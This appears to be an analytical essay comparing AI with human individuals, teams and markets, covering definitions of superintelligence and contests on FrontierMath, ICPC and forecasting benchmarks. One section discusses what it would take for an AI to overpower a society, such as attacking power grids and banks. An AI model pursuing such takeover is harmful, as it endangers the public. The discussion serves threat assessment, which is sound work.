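Research papers show the same trend as patents. Between 1955 and 2000, the average number of authors on a science or engineering paper rose from 1.9 to 3.5. The cost of equipment can't be the whole reason, because the share of papers with more than one author also rose in mathematics, which needs little equipment, from 19% to 57%. In the 1950s, a lone author in science or engineering was more likely than a team to write one of the most cited papers, but by 2000 the reverse was true.

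By 2000, science and engineering papers by teams were getting 2.1 times as many citations as papers by one author. The average team had more than three members, so team papers got fewer citations per author. Teams seem to produce work that individuals can't, or at least don't, but these figures don't show that teams use people's time more efficiently.

*Has Scientific Talent Shifted from Depth to Breadth?* (2026) finds that teams have continued to grow while the topics of papers have become more concentrated. AI may now be changing how team members divide their work. *Scientific exploration, collaboration and labor division in the large language model era* (2026) finds that since 2022 each scientist has reported fewer kinds of contribution to a paper, and coauthors' contributions have overlapped less. It suggests that AI may replace some of what collaborators used to do. The timing is consistent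 with that explanation but can't establish it.

### What a hundred times as many researchers produce

Economists often describe the output of a field with the relation

flow of new ideas = constant × L^k

where L is the number of researchers. If k is 1, doubling the researchers doubles the flow. If k is below 1, the flow grows more slowly than the number of people, for instance because some of them duplicate one another's work.

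With k = 0.5, output grows with the square root of the number of researchers. A hundred times as many researchers produce √100 = 10 times as many ideas, so average output per researcher falls to a tenth.

| Value of k | Flow of ideas with 100 times the researchers | Researchers needed for 10 times the flow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 times | 10 times as many |
| 0.75 | about 32 times | about 22 times as many |
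| 0.5 | 10 times | 100 times as many |

In the working paper *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues (2017) report that economists have reached no consensus on the right value. They mostly use 1 but also try 0.75. They mention an economist who considered values above 1, because researchers can help one another as well as get in one another's way. They also expect less duplication when a field grows gradually than when it doubles in a year.

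If k is well below 1, a field is a less demanding benchmark than its size suggests. With k = 0.5, a field of 10,000 people produces ideas only ten times as fast as a field of 100. A machine could match the larger field's output without doing the work of 10,000 separate researchers. But the relation may not hold for a single person. One researcher working alone on the microprocessor might have produced nothing, because the work needed skills that no one person had. The relation also treats all ideas as interchangeable, an assumption Hidalgo warns against.

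### Eighteen times the effort for the same progress

The relation describes what happens when more people work on the same problems at the same time. Ideas may also become harder to find over time, as researchers use up the easier ones. The published version of the paper, by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), tries to measure this with a simple equation:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

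The best-known case in "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by about 35% a year. Bloom and colleagues measured research effort by dividing the research spending of 30 chip firms and 11 equipment makers by the wages of highly educated workers, which gives the number of researchers the money could have paid for. Between 1971 and 2014 that number rose 18-fold while the growth rate stayed about the same, so by this measure each researcher became 18 times less productive.

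The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues found an 8-fold decline when they included only the share of each firm's research that its patents linked to semiconductors, and a 352-fold decline when they counted only Intel and AMD in this way. The factor also depends on k. If output grows with the square root of effort, 18 times the effort should have raised the growth rate by a factor of about 4.2. Since the rate didn't rise, productivity fell by a factor of 4.2 instead of 18, which is still a large decline.

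The blog Nintil rechecked the data and found that Intel's spending dominated the total, so the figures might partly reflect one company's inefficiency. But even counting only TSMC and the equipment makers, effort rose about 8-fold between 1995 and 2015. Nintil concluded that no plausible selection of firms would remove the decline, and questioned the model instead.

In the model, a constant percentage growth rate counts as normal. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* calls this odd, because after 25 doublings a chip is more than 30 million times as dense as at the start, and the next doubling has to add as much density as all the earlier ones together. Measured by transistors added instead of percentage growth, researchers have become enormously more productive. Bloom and colleagues partly accept the point and concede that it might be more accurate to ask whether exponential growth is getting harder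 to achieve. Their figure is still useful for judging how much research it takes to keep chips improving at the usual pace.

A different objection is that growth depends on more than ideas. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026), in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, followed the patents of US firms over 45 years and found that firms now get more patents, on average, for a given amount of research, but that their growth has declined after accounting for their patents. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* suggests that markets have become worse at rewarding innovative firms. Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms may have become more inclined to file them, but Asterisk notes that the pattern also holds for patents that later inventions built on.

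The two explanations have different consequences for AI. EIG's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* points out that if falling research productivity is the main constraint, adding many artificial researchers is the obvious remedy. If good ideas already fail to reach customers, adding researchers will help less. However, slow markets are a more convincing explanation for the economy as a whole than for chips. If farmers ignore a better seed for years, average crop yields will understate what researchers achieved. Moore's law concerns the number of transistors on the chips that companies make, regardless of how many customers buy them.

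## Where definitions of superhuman AI set the bar

A chip company can do things that none of its engineers can do alone. A machine that outperformed the best engineer but not the company would count as superintelligent under some well-known definitions and fall far short of others, because the definitions compare the machine with different groups of humans.

### From the cleverest person to all of humanity

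In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician I. J. Good set the bar at the individual human. He described a machine that would "far surpass" any person, however clever, at all intellectual work. Because designing machines is part of that work, he reasoned that such a machine could design a better one.

But designing computers has long been group work. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998) put the number of engineers behind a new chip at about 400. A machine that beat each of them separately might still be unable to replace the whole group, since each may know things the others don't. A machine that "far" surpassed any individual, as Good required, might be able to, but he didn't specify how far is enough.

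Bostrom's 1998 definition used individuals as the benchmark. A superintelligence had to be much smarter than "the best human brains in practically every field", including science, wisdom and social skills. The main definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, as quoted in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (Chilson and Schwitzgebel, 2026), is an intellect that greatly exceeds the performance of "humans" in virtually all domains of interest. "Humans" could mean individuals or everyone together. Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom separates the two when he imagines a system that reaches a human baseline, later matches the combined ability of all humanity, and eventually goes far beyond that.

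The book also distinguishes speed, collective and quality superintelligence. *Superintelligence 5*, a guide for a reading group on the book, compares them to baking a cake faster, baking more cakes and baking better cakes. A speed superintelligence does what a person does, but much faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is best at jobs those minds can divide up. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, much as people can do things that other animals can't.

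More minds cannot always replace a faster one. In the reading guide's example, a person working at ten times normal speed would find a fact online in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching at once would be only a little quicker than one. The bar for the collective form is also higher. According to the EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom required it to vastly outperform any current cognitive system, so today's companies and research fields do not count as superintelligent.

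*Levels of AGI* (2024), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, replaced the single threshold with five levels, all measured against individuals. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person. A "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult, an "expert" one reaches the 90th percentile of skilled adults, and a "virtuoso" one the 99th. A "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Counting only skilled adults raises the bar considerably for tasks like reading X-rays, where the comparison is with the median radiologist rather than the median adult, who can't read them at all. Even a superhuman system could lose to a team, because teams sometimes outperform their best member.

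In *Clarifying and predicting AGI*, Richard Ngo (2023) sets a bar that varies with time and group size. He calls a system a t-AGI if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time t. A one-second AGI would beat them at recognising objects in pictures, a one-hour AGI at sitting exams or diagnosing patients, and a one-month AGI at writing an operating system. A (t, n)-AGI beats any group of n people who work together for time t. Ngo usually thinks of superintelligence as a system that beats all 8 billion people working for a year.

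A commenter objected that the time limit leaves out preparation. The physicist Ed Witten could answer some questions about string theory in a second, but only because he had spent years on the subject. Ngo replied that testing a machine on whatever an expert happened to have been studying would be unfair, and that if the work took the expert a month, a fair comparison would give the machine the same month-long project.

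The term AGI can refer to very different bars. In *What are AGI and superintelligence?*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human* (2025), the physicist Anthony Aguirre defines "full" AGI as matching top experts at essentially all cognitive tasks. He notes that no single human can do this and that it would take a large group of top experts. His definition of superintelligence requires outperforming collective human expertise.

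OpenAI's descriptions have varied too. Fortune (2024) reported that the company's five-level scale of progress ended with AI that can do the work of an organization, and that OpenAI had described superintelligence as more intelligent than all humans combined. Tiwari (2026) reported that the company later described systems that outperform the smartest humans even when those humans use AI.

| Source | Term | Humans the machine must beat or match |
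|---|---|---|
| Good | Ultraintelligent machine | Any individual, however clever |
| Bostrom, 1998 | Superintelligence | The best individuals in practically every field |
| Morris and colleagues | Competent AGI | The median skilled adult |
| Morris and colleagues | Superhuman AGI | Every individual |
| Ngo | Superintelligence | 8 billion people working together for a year |
| Aguirre | Full AGI | Top experts in essentially every field |
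| Genewein and colleagues | Artificial superintelligence | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and the technology of 2010 |

### Twenty thousand experts for ten years

The bar in the last row, set by Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is unusually specific. To count as superintelligent, a system must outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks. They have in mind groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts, roughly the size of a specialised research field or a large corporation, working on a single problem for ten years. The system must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

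Over ten years, 20,000 experts put in 200,000 person-years of work, or 5,000 forty-year careers. At 2,000 working hours per person-year, that is 400 million hours. The machine would have one year to do better. To get through the same amount of work in that time, it would have to do about 46,000 hours of expert work every hour, day and night.

A human group would probably need more than 200,000 people to finish in a year. If output grows only with the square root of the number of researchers, it would need 2 million.

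Ngo's bar is 8 billion people working for a year, which is 40,000 times as many person-years as 20,000 experts working for ten years. With the same square-root relation, though, the 8 billion would produce only about 63 times as much. Even that is an overestimate, because most of them aren't experts. The experts also have more time, which matters if each experiment depends on the result of the last one.

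Genewein and colleagues set the bar at the best result that people recruited from the whole population could achieve, either alone or in a group of the ideal size. A machine can't pass by beating a badly run group. But nobody can assemble the ideal group to test it, so an evaluator would have to estimate its performance from real groups, which lose some of their potential to poor coordination.

The speed requirement is hard to apply to slow tasks. Genewein and colleagues themselves list real time among the limits on any superintelligence, because an experiment that can't be simulated accurately has to run at its own pace. If the only way to learn whether a treatment works is to follow patients for ten years, no machine can find out sooner. The words "virtually all tasks" leave room for such exceptions, but it isn't clear how many exceptions a superintelligence could have.

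### Why the humans get the technology of 2010

Genewein and colleagues chose a date early enough that, in their judgment, the experts could not build a superintelligence within ten years and give it the problem. Their judgment has some historical support. The real field of AI started from the same point and by 2020 had produced GPT-3, a language model that wrote fluent paragraphs but often got long sums wrong. A better-coordinated field might have gone further, but it would also have needed to leave time for the original problem.

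A fixed date also stops the bar from rising as technology improves, but the bar becomes less informative over time. A machine built in 2040 would count as superintelligent if it outperformed 20,000 experts with the technology of 2010, even if it lost to 20,000 experts with the software of 2040.

OpenAI's later description avoids this by letting the humans use AI. But if they can use the system being tested, it can outperform them only when they use it badly.

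Genewein and colleagues also consider a test they call "human obsolescence", which compares a system working alone with the same system working with a large group of people. If the results are virtually identical, people no longer add anything. Suppose a group of experts solves 40 of 100 problems, the system solves 90, and the two together solve 96. The system is far better than the experts but fails the test, because adding the experts still yields six more solutions. This bar could be much higher than the one based on 2010 if people keep finding ways to extend their abilities with AI.

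They decided against using it, partly because the name is easy to misunderstand. Even if people could no longer improve a system's answers, the system would still need them in order to produce work they find worthwhile.

### Are companies and states already superintelligent?

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, holds that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. In a talk covered by the Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as examples, since all have capabilities that individuals lack. He cares less about whether a system completes tasks as a human would than about whether it monitors itself and responds to new information. He cites Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing in which workers received selected information about the wider production process and got better at improving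 their own part of it.

Google researchers Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) make a similar claim about ancient bookkeeping in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*. They describe a Sumerian scribe who ran a grain accounting system without understanding what it did for the economy, and conclude that the system was "functionally more intelligent than he was". The system did something the scribe couldn't, but this compares them on only one task, and the system couldn't have haggled with a merchant or taught a child to write.

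Organizations exceed individuals in breadth and volume. AISafety.info, a website that explains AI risk, points out that a company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, an entry in the online encyclopedia Arbital, adds that Boeing can design a far better airliner than any one of its engineers could.

People can divide these jobs into parts, and companies gain much less on jobs they can't divide. Arbital imagines a company the size of Microsoft entering a Go match in 2010. It could choose its strongest player but would probably not play far above that person's level, so it would lose to the world champion. Arbital also cites Kasparov's win over the World Team, but that game is weaker support because a team of mostly much weaker players could have drawn until move 54.

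Organizations are also slow compared with their members. *Superintelligence 5* gives the example of someone stealing chewing gum from a Target store. An employee can react at once, but the company decided how to handle theft months or years earlier, when it set up its procedures. Bostrom made a similar point in 1998 when he excluded companies and the scientific community from his definition, because nobody can have a real-time conversation with "the scientific community". A scientist can answer in conversation, but only from personal knowledge, and collecting the views of the whole field takes much longer.

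Another objection is that organizations are less versatile than people. The essay *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* attributes this view to Luke Muehlhauser, who worked on AI safety. The objection is not very convincing when there is plenty of time, because a company can give almost any task to someone who can do it. The essay also counts an organization's computers as part of the organization, which makes it even more versatile.

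Arbital's more demanding test is efficiency. An agent is efficient relative to you if you can't systematically predict its mistakes. The price of a heavily traded share is close to efficient over short periods. If you could reliably tell that it would rise by 10% next month, other investors would probably have noticed too and already bought the share. Similarly, an ordinary chess player can't systematically predict a strong program's mistakes, and should assume that a strange-looking move is a good one.

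Companies don't meet this standard. Arbital argues that people can often see a better strategy than the one a company is following, and that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid. The price may also jump when a company fires its chief executive, which suggests that many investors had already seen the mistake but couldn't profit from correcting it.

Outsiders who spot a company's mistakes are good evidence that it is inefficient only if they do so repeatedly and in advance. A large company has thousands of critics, and some of them will be right about any given decision by luck. Individuals also fail the efficiency test, so a company's failure doesn't show that it is less capable than a person. As a reply to a comment on the AI Impacts article points out, efficiency is relative. When stock market investors judge a decision better than the company that made it,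 one human group has outperformed another that is usually much smaller.

Numbers may also be a poor substitute for rare ability. AISafety.info suggests that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, where Albert Einstein succeeded. Nobody has tested this, and a lot depends on the word "average", because real physicists vary. If one physicist in 10,000 could have made the discovery, the chance that a random group of 10,000 includes at least one such person is

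1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%

The group would still have to recognise that person's idea as the right one. But a company or a state can try to find an Einstein and hire one, so the example applies more to groups of similar people than to organizations in general. Under DeepMind's definition, which lets the human side rely on its best individual, a machine that only equalled Einstein would not have beaten the collective at physics.

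Whether organizations are superintelligent therefore depends mostly on the definition. They far exceed individuals on work that can be divided into parts, but they have no comparable advantage in speed, and the quality of their best ideas depends heavily on whom they employ. An ordinary large company can't qualify by DeepMind's standard, because a superintelligence has to outperform groups of that size.

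### Whether any single bar makes sense

Rodriguez Louro and Rodger reject comparisons between AI and individuals. They object that essays and exams, like traditional intelligence tests, are culturally biased and reward practice. This is a reason to distrust the tests, but it doesn't support comparing AI with groups instead, since a team's exam result would have the same faults. Their better argument is that no scientist or engineer works alone. Evans and colleagues likewise find it unclear what "human scale" means if human intelligence is already a property of groups.

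Evans and colleagues think even a single AI model can resemble a group. They report that reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1, which write out their working before they answer, produce something like a debate among different points of view. Encouraging this debate made the models more accurate. But all the points of view come from the same trained model, so combining them can't pool separately gathered evidence as a jury or a research team can.

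Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that intelligence doesn't fit on one scale. Suppose a system scores 95 at reading contracts and 40 at calming angry customers, while a person scores 60 at both. If the tasks count equally, the system averages 67.5 to the person's 60. If calming customers counts three times as much, the system's average falls to (95 + 3 × 40)/4 = 53.75, below the person's 60. They consider every such weighting arbitrary. They also object that people keep revising what counts as human-level, as they did after computers mastered chess, and that the standard favors whatever humans are good at. They would drop the terms AGI and superintelligence.

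This argument weakens "human-level" more than "superintelligence". A system that beats the person at both tasks is better overall, whatever weight each task gets. Bostrom requires superiority in virtually all domains, as do Genewein and colleagues, so the weights matter only for the few exceptions. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that such a system is likely, since people will probably keep some strengths as long as AI works differently from a brain. They may be right, but their prediction about AI doesn't show that the definition is flawed.

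Majumdar (2026) argues in *The Relativity of AGI* that "human" is not a well-defined benchmark either, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools. He also argues that calling a system an AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies which tasks count, how often each comes up, how to score them, and what resources the system can use. The purpose of a comparison can settle most of these choices.

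### Replacing a worker, advancing a science, overpowering a society

An employer who wants to replace a worker should compare the machine with the person who would otherwise do the job, with their usual tools and occasional help from colleagues. The median skilled adult in *Levels of AGI* is close to this standard, and Good's cleverest individual is far too demanding. But a percentile doesn't measure cost. A system at the 40th percentile may be worth using if it is much cheaper than a person and its mistakes are easy to fix.

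According to Aguirre, leaked documents showed that a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft defined AGI as AI that generates $100 billion in revenue for OpenAI. A system could reach that figure by doing one popular task well, so the figure is a poor guide to which workers the system could replace. An employer who wants to replace a whole department also needs evidence about the work its staff do together, such as agreeing on priorities and handing over unfinished work.

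For a machine to advance a science, it has to help produce results sooner than the field would have with its current tools. Researchers in 2026 already have AI, so the technology of 2010 is the wrong baseline. The machine doesn't have to outperform the field. It has to improve what the humans achieve, which is roughly the reverse of the test for human obsolescence. In Kitcher's example of the 20 chemists, eight people using the less promising method added 24 percentage points to the chance of success. A machine that was worse than the field but worked differently could be valuable in the same way. To take over the science, a machine would have to do much more, because it would need to handle the whole range of problems and not just those that suit it.

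If the concern is that a machine could overpower a society, the benchmark should be everything that society could use to resist, including its own AI. Arbital's account of why companies don't take over suggests why that bar is high. A company faces rival companies, alliances and governments, all made up of people who think as fast as its own staff, and its executives may go to prison if they break the law. A much faster machine might escape some of these constraints, but beating one company would be weak evidence that it could beat all of these groups together.

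In other respects the bar is lower than DeepMind's. Real societies are poorly coordinated and may take months to agree that a threat exists. The machine also would not need to be better in virtually every domain. It might do enormous damage just by breaking into power grids and banks faster than anyone could repair them, even if it were very bad at biology.

A reader commenting on the AI Impacts article also proposes different bars for different goals. The reader suggests that an AI would probably have to match a large scientific institute before it could improve itself, and that to influence human life it should outperform the past hundred years of science, perhaps 10 to 100 times as fast. The numbers are guesses, and the second bar seems too high, since a single invention such as the contraceptive pill has changed how millions of people live.

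## AI against teams, crowds and markets

Organisers have run contests between AI systems and groups of people, including teams of mathematicians, professional forecasters and traders in prediction markets. These groups are much smaller than 20,000 experts working for ten years, which would be impractical to assemble for a test. In several of the contests, whether the AI system won or lost depends on how one combines the human results.

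### Eight teams of mathematicians

FrontierMath is a benchmark of very difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the research group that runs it, held a competition at MIT in 2025 to find out how well people do on it. About forty exceptional undergraduates and subject experts competed in eight teams of four or five. Each team had 4.5 hours for 23 problems. Teams could write code and use the internet, but they couldn't use generative AI or ask outsiders for help. Epoch compared the teams with o4-mini-medium, an OpenAI model that was then among the best on the benchmark.

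| Result | Share of problems solved | Number out of 23 |
|---|---|---|
| Average team | 19% | between 4 and 5 |
| o4-mini-medium | 22% | 5 |
| The stronger teams | up to about 26% | 6 |
| At least one of the eight teams | 35% | 8 |

The model beat the average team by less than one problem and lost to the stronger teams by one. Epoch reasonably called this "roughly on par". Only the last row shows a clear human lead, and that row gives the humans eight attempts at each problem and the model one. Suppose each team has a 5% chance of solving a certain problem, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them solves it is

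1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%

No team has become any better at mathematics, but the chance of success is almost seven times as high.

Luck explains only part of the difference between 19% and 35%. Sixteen of the problems needed specialist knowledge of topology, algebraic geometry, combinatorics or number theory, and no team had experts in all four fields. Combining the eight teams' answers also combines their expertise, which a better-chosen team would have had from the start. Epoch therefore estimated human performance on these problems at 20% to 30%.

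Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models*, from October 2025, found that AI had solved 57% of the problems at least once over many runs. This figure is more comparable to the humans' 35% than o4-mini-medium's single-run score is, although it covers the whole benchmark and many more than eight attempts.

AI scores have since risen so much that the choice among these baselines hardly matters for FrontierMath. In July 2025, Epoch added a harder set of problems, Tier 4, on which the best score was then about 5%. According to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*, Epoch measured Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 88% on Tier 4 and 87% on the original Tiers 1 to 3. In September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported a Tier 4 score of 98% for the model of that name. According to *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath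 Tier 4* (2026), from the Chinese technology site QbitAI (量子位), Epoch now considers Tier 4 saturated because every problem in it has been solved at least once by an AI system.

The new scores aren't strictly comparable with those from MIT. In June 2026 Epoch released a corrected version of the benchmark, which addressed errors in 42% of the problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*. Some of the problems the teams failed may therefore have had wrong answer keys. The competition problems also differed in difficulty from the full set. Epoch's attempt to adjust for this raised the average team's score to about 30% and the combined teams' score to 52%, which is still far below 87%. The adjustment probably overstates the human scores, because it would have given o4-mini-medium 37%, and that model actually scored 19% on the full benchmark.

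OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to many of the problems, but the available evidence doesn't support the suspicion that its models have seen them. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 55% of the Tier 4 problems that Epoch had withheld from OpenAI and 25% of the others. The difference wasn't statistically significant, but cheating would have produced a difference in the opposite direction.

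A more basic limit is that every FrontierMath problem has a known answer because its author found one, typically after weeks of research for a Tier 4 problem. The whole research field, given unlimited time, would therefore score close to 100%. FrontierMath can show that a machine does better than a good team working for an afternoon, but only problems that nobody has solved can show that it does better than the field.

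### Twelve problems out of twelve

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university teams of three share one computer and have five hours. At the 2025 final, OpenAI's system solved all 12 problems and the best human team solved 11, as The Decoder reported in *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025). The system had the same five-hour limit.

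Counting every problem that any team solved, instead of only the best team's, would not have raised the human score here. More than a hundred teams competed, and according to Google, whose own system solved ten problems, none of them solved Problem C. The best team solved the other 11, so the combined score was also 11. The extra attempts added nothing because the teams tended to fail on the same problem.

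OpenAI said that its first submission was correct on 11 of the 12 problems and that the hardest took nine submissions. Human teams may also resubmit, with a time penalty. But OpenAI had several models generating candidate solutions and another choosing which to submit, so its system was more like a large team than a single contestant. Three students sharing one keyboard can test far fewer ideas. The result is also little evidence of how AI compares with professional programmers who have a week to work. The judges who wrote the problems had solved all 12 beforehand.

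### How to score a forecast

Judges can check answers to mathematics and programming problems at once, but they have to wait for events before they can score forecasts. Forecasting contests usually score probabilities with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't.

Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. The forecast's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the bank cuts rates and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and a confident mistake scores much worse than a cautious one. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 whatever happens.

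ForecastBench, the best-known benchmark for AI forecasting, converts the average score into a Brier Index:

index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100

Always answering 50% earns 50 points on this scale, and perfect foresight earns 100. The correct 80% forecast above would earn 80.

### The dispute over superforecasters

ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset questions" from records such as share prices and temperatures. "Market questions" come from forecasting platforms such as Polymarket and Metaculus, and more often concern one-off events. The human benchmark is the median forecast of a group of superforecasters, people with a proven record of unusually accurate probability forecasts.

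Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*, published in July 2026, found several systems statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The best came from Cassi AI, followed by entries from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's system was also the first named entry to rank above the superforecasters on market questions.

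The test behind this claim estimates how often chance alone would produce a gap like the observed one if the two sides were equally accurate. The result was 41% for Cassi and 14% for DeepMind. Both figures are compatible with equal accuracy, but also with a modest difference that the sample is too small to reveal. The Institute said that the results fit parity better than an AI lead. It also conceded that it had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024 and that its statistical method for comparing them with newer systems becomes less reliable over time.

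A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's earlier post, *How well can large language models predict the future*, complained that it was unfair to compare one model with a crowd's median forecast, because the median pools many people's judgement. The objection is weaker for Cassi's system, which breaks a question into parts, searches for news, collects forecasts from several models and uses another model to weigh their reasoning.

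Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, thinks the comparison is unfair to the humans. Its reply, *Not So Fast*, calls the human baseline a snapshot of people who worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts. In April, the company's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* had already said that about eight people forecast each question, while even a basic client order gets at least 16, who can revise their forecasts as news arrives. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the answer. But the Institute accepts that the baseline is old, and the complaint about teamwork is plausible, since the company cites a randomized trial in which teams of forecasters consistently beat individuals.

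If human skill at forecasting changes slowly, the age of the forecasts matters less than Good Judgment suggests. The lack of discussion among the forecasters is a stronger objection, because it means that AI has matched the pooled forecasts of skilled individuals, but not necessarily the same people working as an organized team.

Good Judgment also complains that some systems may be copying market prices. ForecastBench gives entrants a recent market price for each market question, and GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with those prices. On 26 of 122 questions, it submitted exactly the price it had been given.

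The Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, but it doesn't appear to have published any results by early December.

### The market price as an opponent

A prediction market turns many people's opinions into one number. If a contract pays $1 when an event happens and trades at 36 cents, the market is putting the chance at about 36%. Anyone who thinks this too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up. As with Hayek's tin, the price can reflect news that most of those who read it have never heard. (Metaculus pools forecasts without any trading, but ForecastBench uses its figure in the same way.)

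Every entrant sees the market price, so the natural test of skill is whether a forecaster improves on it. Dominus calculated from ForecastBench's published data that someone who submitted this price as their forecast would have scored 70.9 on the Brier Index in August 2026 (*The Copier Line*, 2026). The superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6, but 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries did no better than copying the price.

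The published scores are consistent with this analysis. On the 57 market questions resolved since 2024, the superforecasters' Brier score was 0.0830 and the market's was 0.1003, so they beat the market by 0.0173. Across all benchmark questions, the market's score was 0.0769. Subtracting 0.0173 gives 0.0596, and (1 − √0.0596) × 100 = 75.6, the figure on the leaderboard.

The same calculation explains an apparent decline in the superforecasters' score. In April, Good Judgment correctly reported that score as 80.3, against 75.8 for the best AI. By August it had fallen by almost five points, even though the superforecasters had made no new forecasts, because the benchmark had added questions on which the market's forecasts were less accurate.

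However, Dominus's most striking claim needs correcting. Of 527 sets of forecasts, 442 did significantly worse than the market and none did significantly better, after adjusting for the number of tests. Dominus describes this as losing to "the price they were handed", but the test uses the price on the day the forecasts were due, which was ten days newer and more accurate. Some of the 442 may have matched the older price they saw. Entrants with internet access could have looked up the newer price, so using it isn't unreasonable, but it is a harder standard than Dominus's wording implies.

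Cassi's system and the superforecasters both beat even the newer price by margins that would be significant if each were the only one tested. Looking at them separately is fair because the dispute had already singled them out. They seem to be exceptions. In June 2026, before Cassi took the lead, Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) found that leading models added almost nothing to the market's forecast, and that superforecasters added much more in the one round with human data.

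ForecastBench also runs its own simple models with and without access to the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always answering 50%. It rose to 68.1 when they were given the price, but they would have scored higher by simply repeating it.

The superforecasters saw the market price too, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right". So on market questions, both the AI system and the superforecasters start from a human crowd's answer and try to correct it. A system that corrects it better than superforecasters do has not shown that it could replace the crowd.

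Good Judgment cites a separate test in which the Financial Times compared an AI system with the market on US interest-rate decisions. By Good Judgment's account, the AI only matched the market and relied heavily on market trackers, while superforecasters have consistently beaten the market on such decisions. Its main example is September 2025, when superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance and the market gave it a little over 90%. The cut happened, but the superforecasters' advantage was tiny, since a forecast of 92% would have had a Brier score of 0.0064 instead of zero. One correct forecast is also not enough to distinguish good judgement from overconfidence.

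### Ten professionals and 274 bots

The forecasting platform Metaculus compares people and AI on the same questions at about the same time, so the human baseline isn't out of date. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* describes the rules for early 2026. Ten professional forecasters, chosen for their record on the site, answered 99 of the bots' questions. They had three days for each question and could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in comments. The bots had an hour and a half for each and couldn't see the professionals' answers.

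Metaculus then combined the forecasts on each side, using the median for yes-or-no questions. If the event happens, the bots' score is

100 × ln(bots' probability ÷ professionals' probability)

A score of zero is a tie, and a negative score is a win for the professionals. For each average score, the last column of the table shows the probability that would earn the bots that score on a single question if the professionals had said 70% and the event had happened.

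| Contest | Bots' average score | Equivalent forecast by the bots |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | 62.5% |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | 64.0% |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | 58.6% |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | 57.3% |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | 69.1% |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | 69.8% |

The summer figures come from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published on 1 December. The professionals' lead of 0.26 points per question was far from statistically significant, and the bots' improvement since spring was not significant either. Good Judgment said in July that Metaculus professionals had won every contest "by a large margin". This fits the results up to mid-2025 but not those of 2026.

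These scores compare the professionals with a team of the ten best bots. A team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, about as badly as the best ten did in 2024. Most of the extra bots were weaker, and many probably made the same mistakes. In the spring contest, Metaculus ran 65 of the bots, giving them the same instructions but different underlying models. Teams in that contest stopped improving at about ten members.

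Individual scores favor the humans more. In the summer contest, four of the ten professionals beat every bot, and professionals took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring. The humans may do better on this measure because the professionals could read one another's forecasts, so each person's answer already contained some of the group's knowledge. The bots worked separately and had more to gain from being combined. If so, the individual ranking understates how well the bots forecast relative to the professionals.

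Bots have also done well in contests open to everyone. De Neufville (2026) reported in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that in late August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the Summer 2026 Metaculus Cup. De Neufville works with an AI forecasting company, but had written a year earlier that the best models couldn't compete with the best people.

### What a fair contest must equalize

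Time is one of the hardest conditions to make fair. At MIT, five people who divided up the problems had about 59 person-minutes for each. In a survey, participants reported spending about 40 minutes on their favorite problem. The model took between 5 and 20 minutes per problem. Epoch thought people might have done much better with more time. Metaculus gives its professionals 48 times as long as the bots, which may be about right because people have other work and need to sleep. Testing both sides at several time limits would be more informative than looking for one fair limit.

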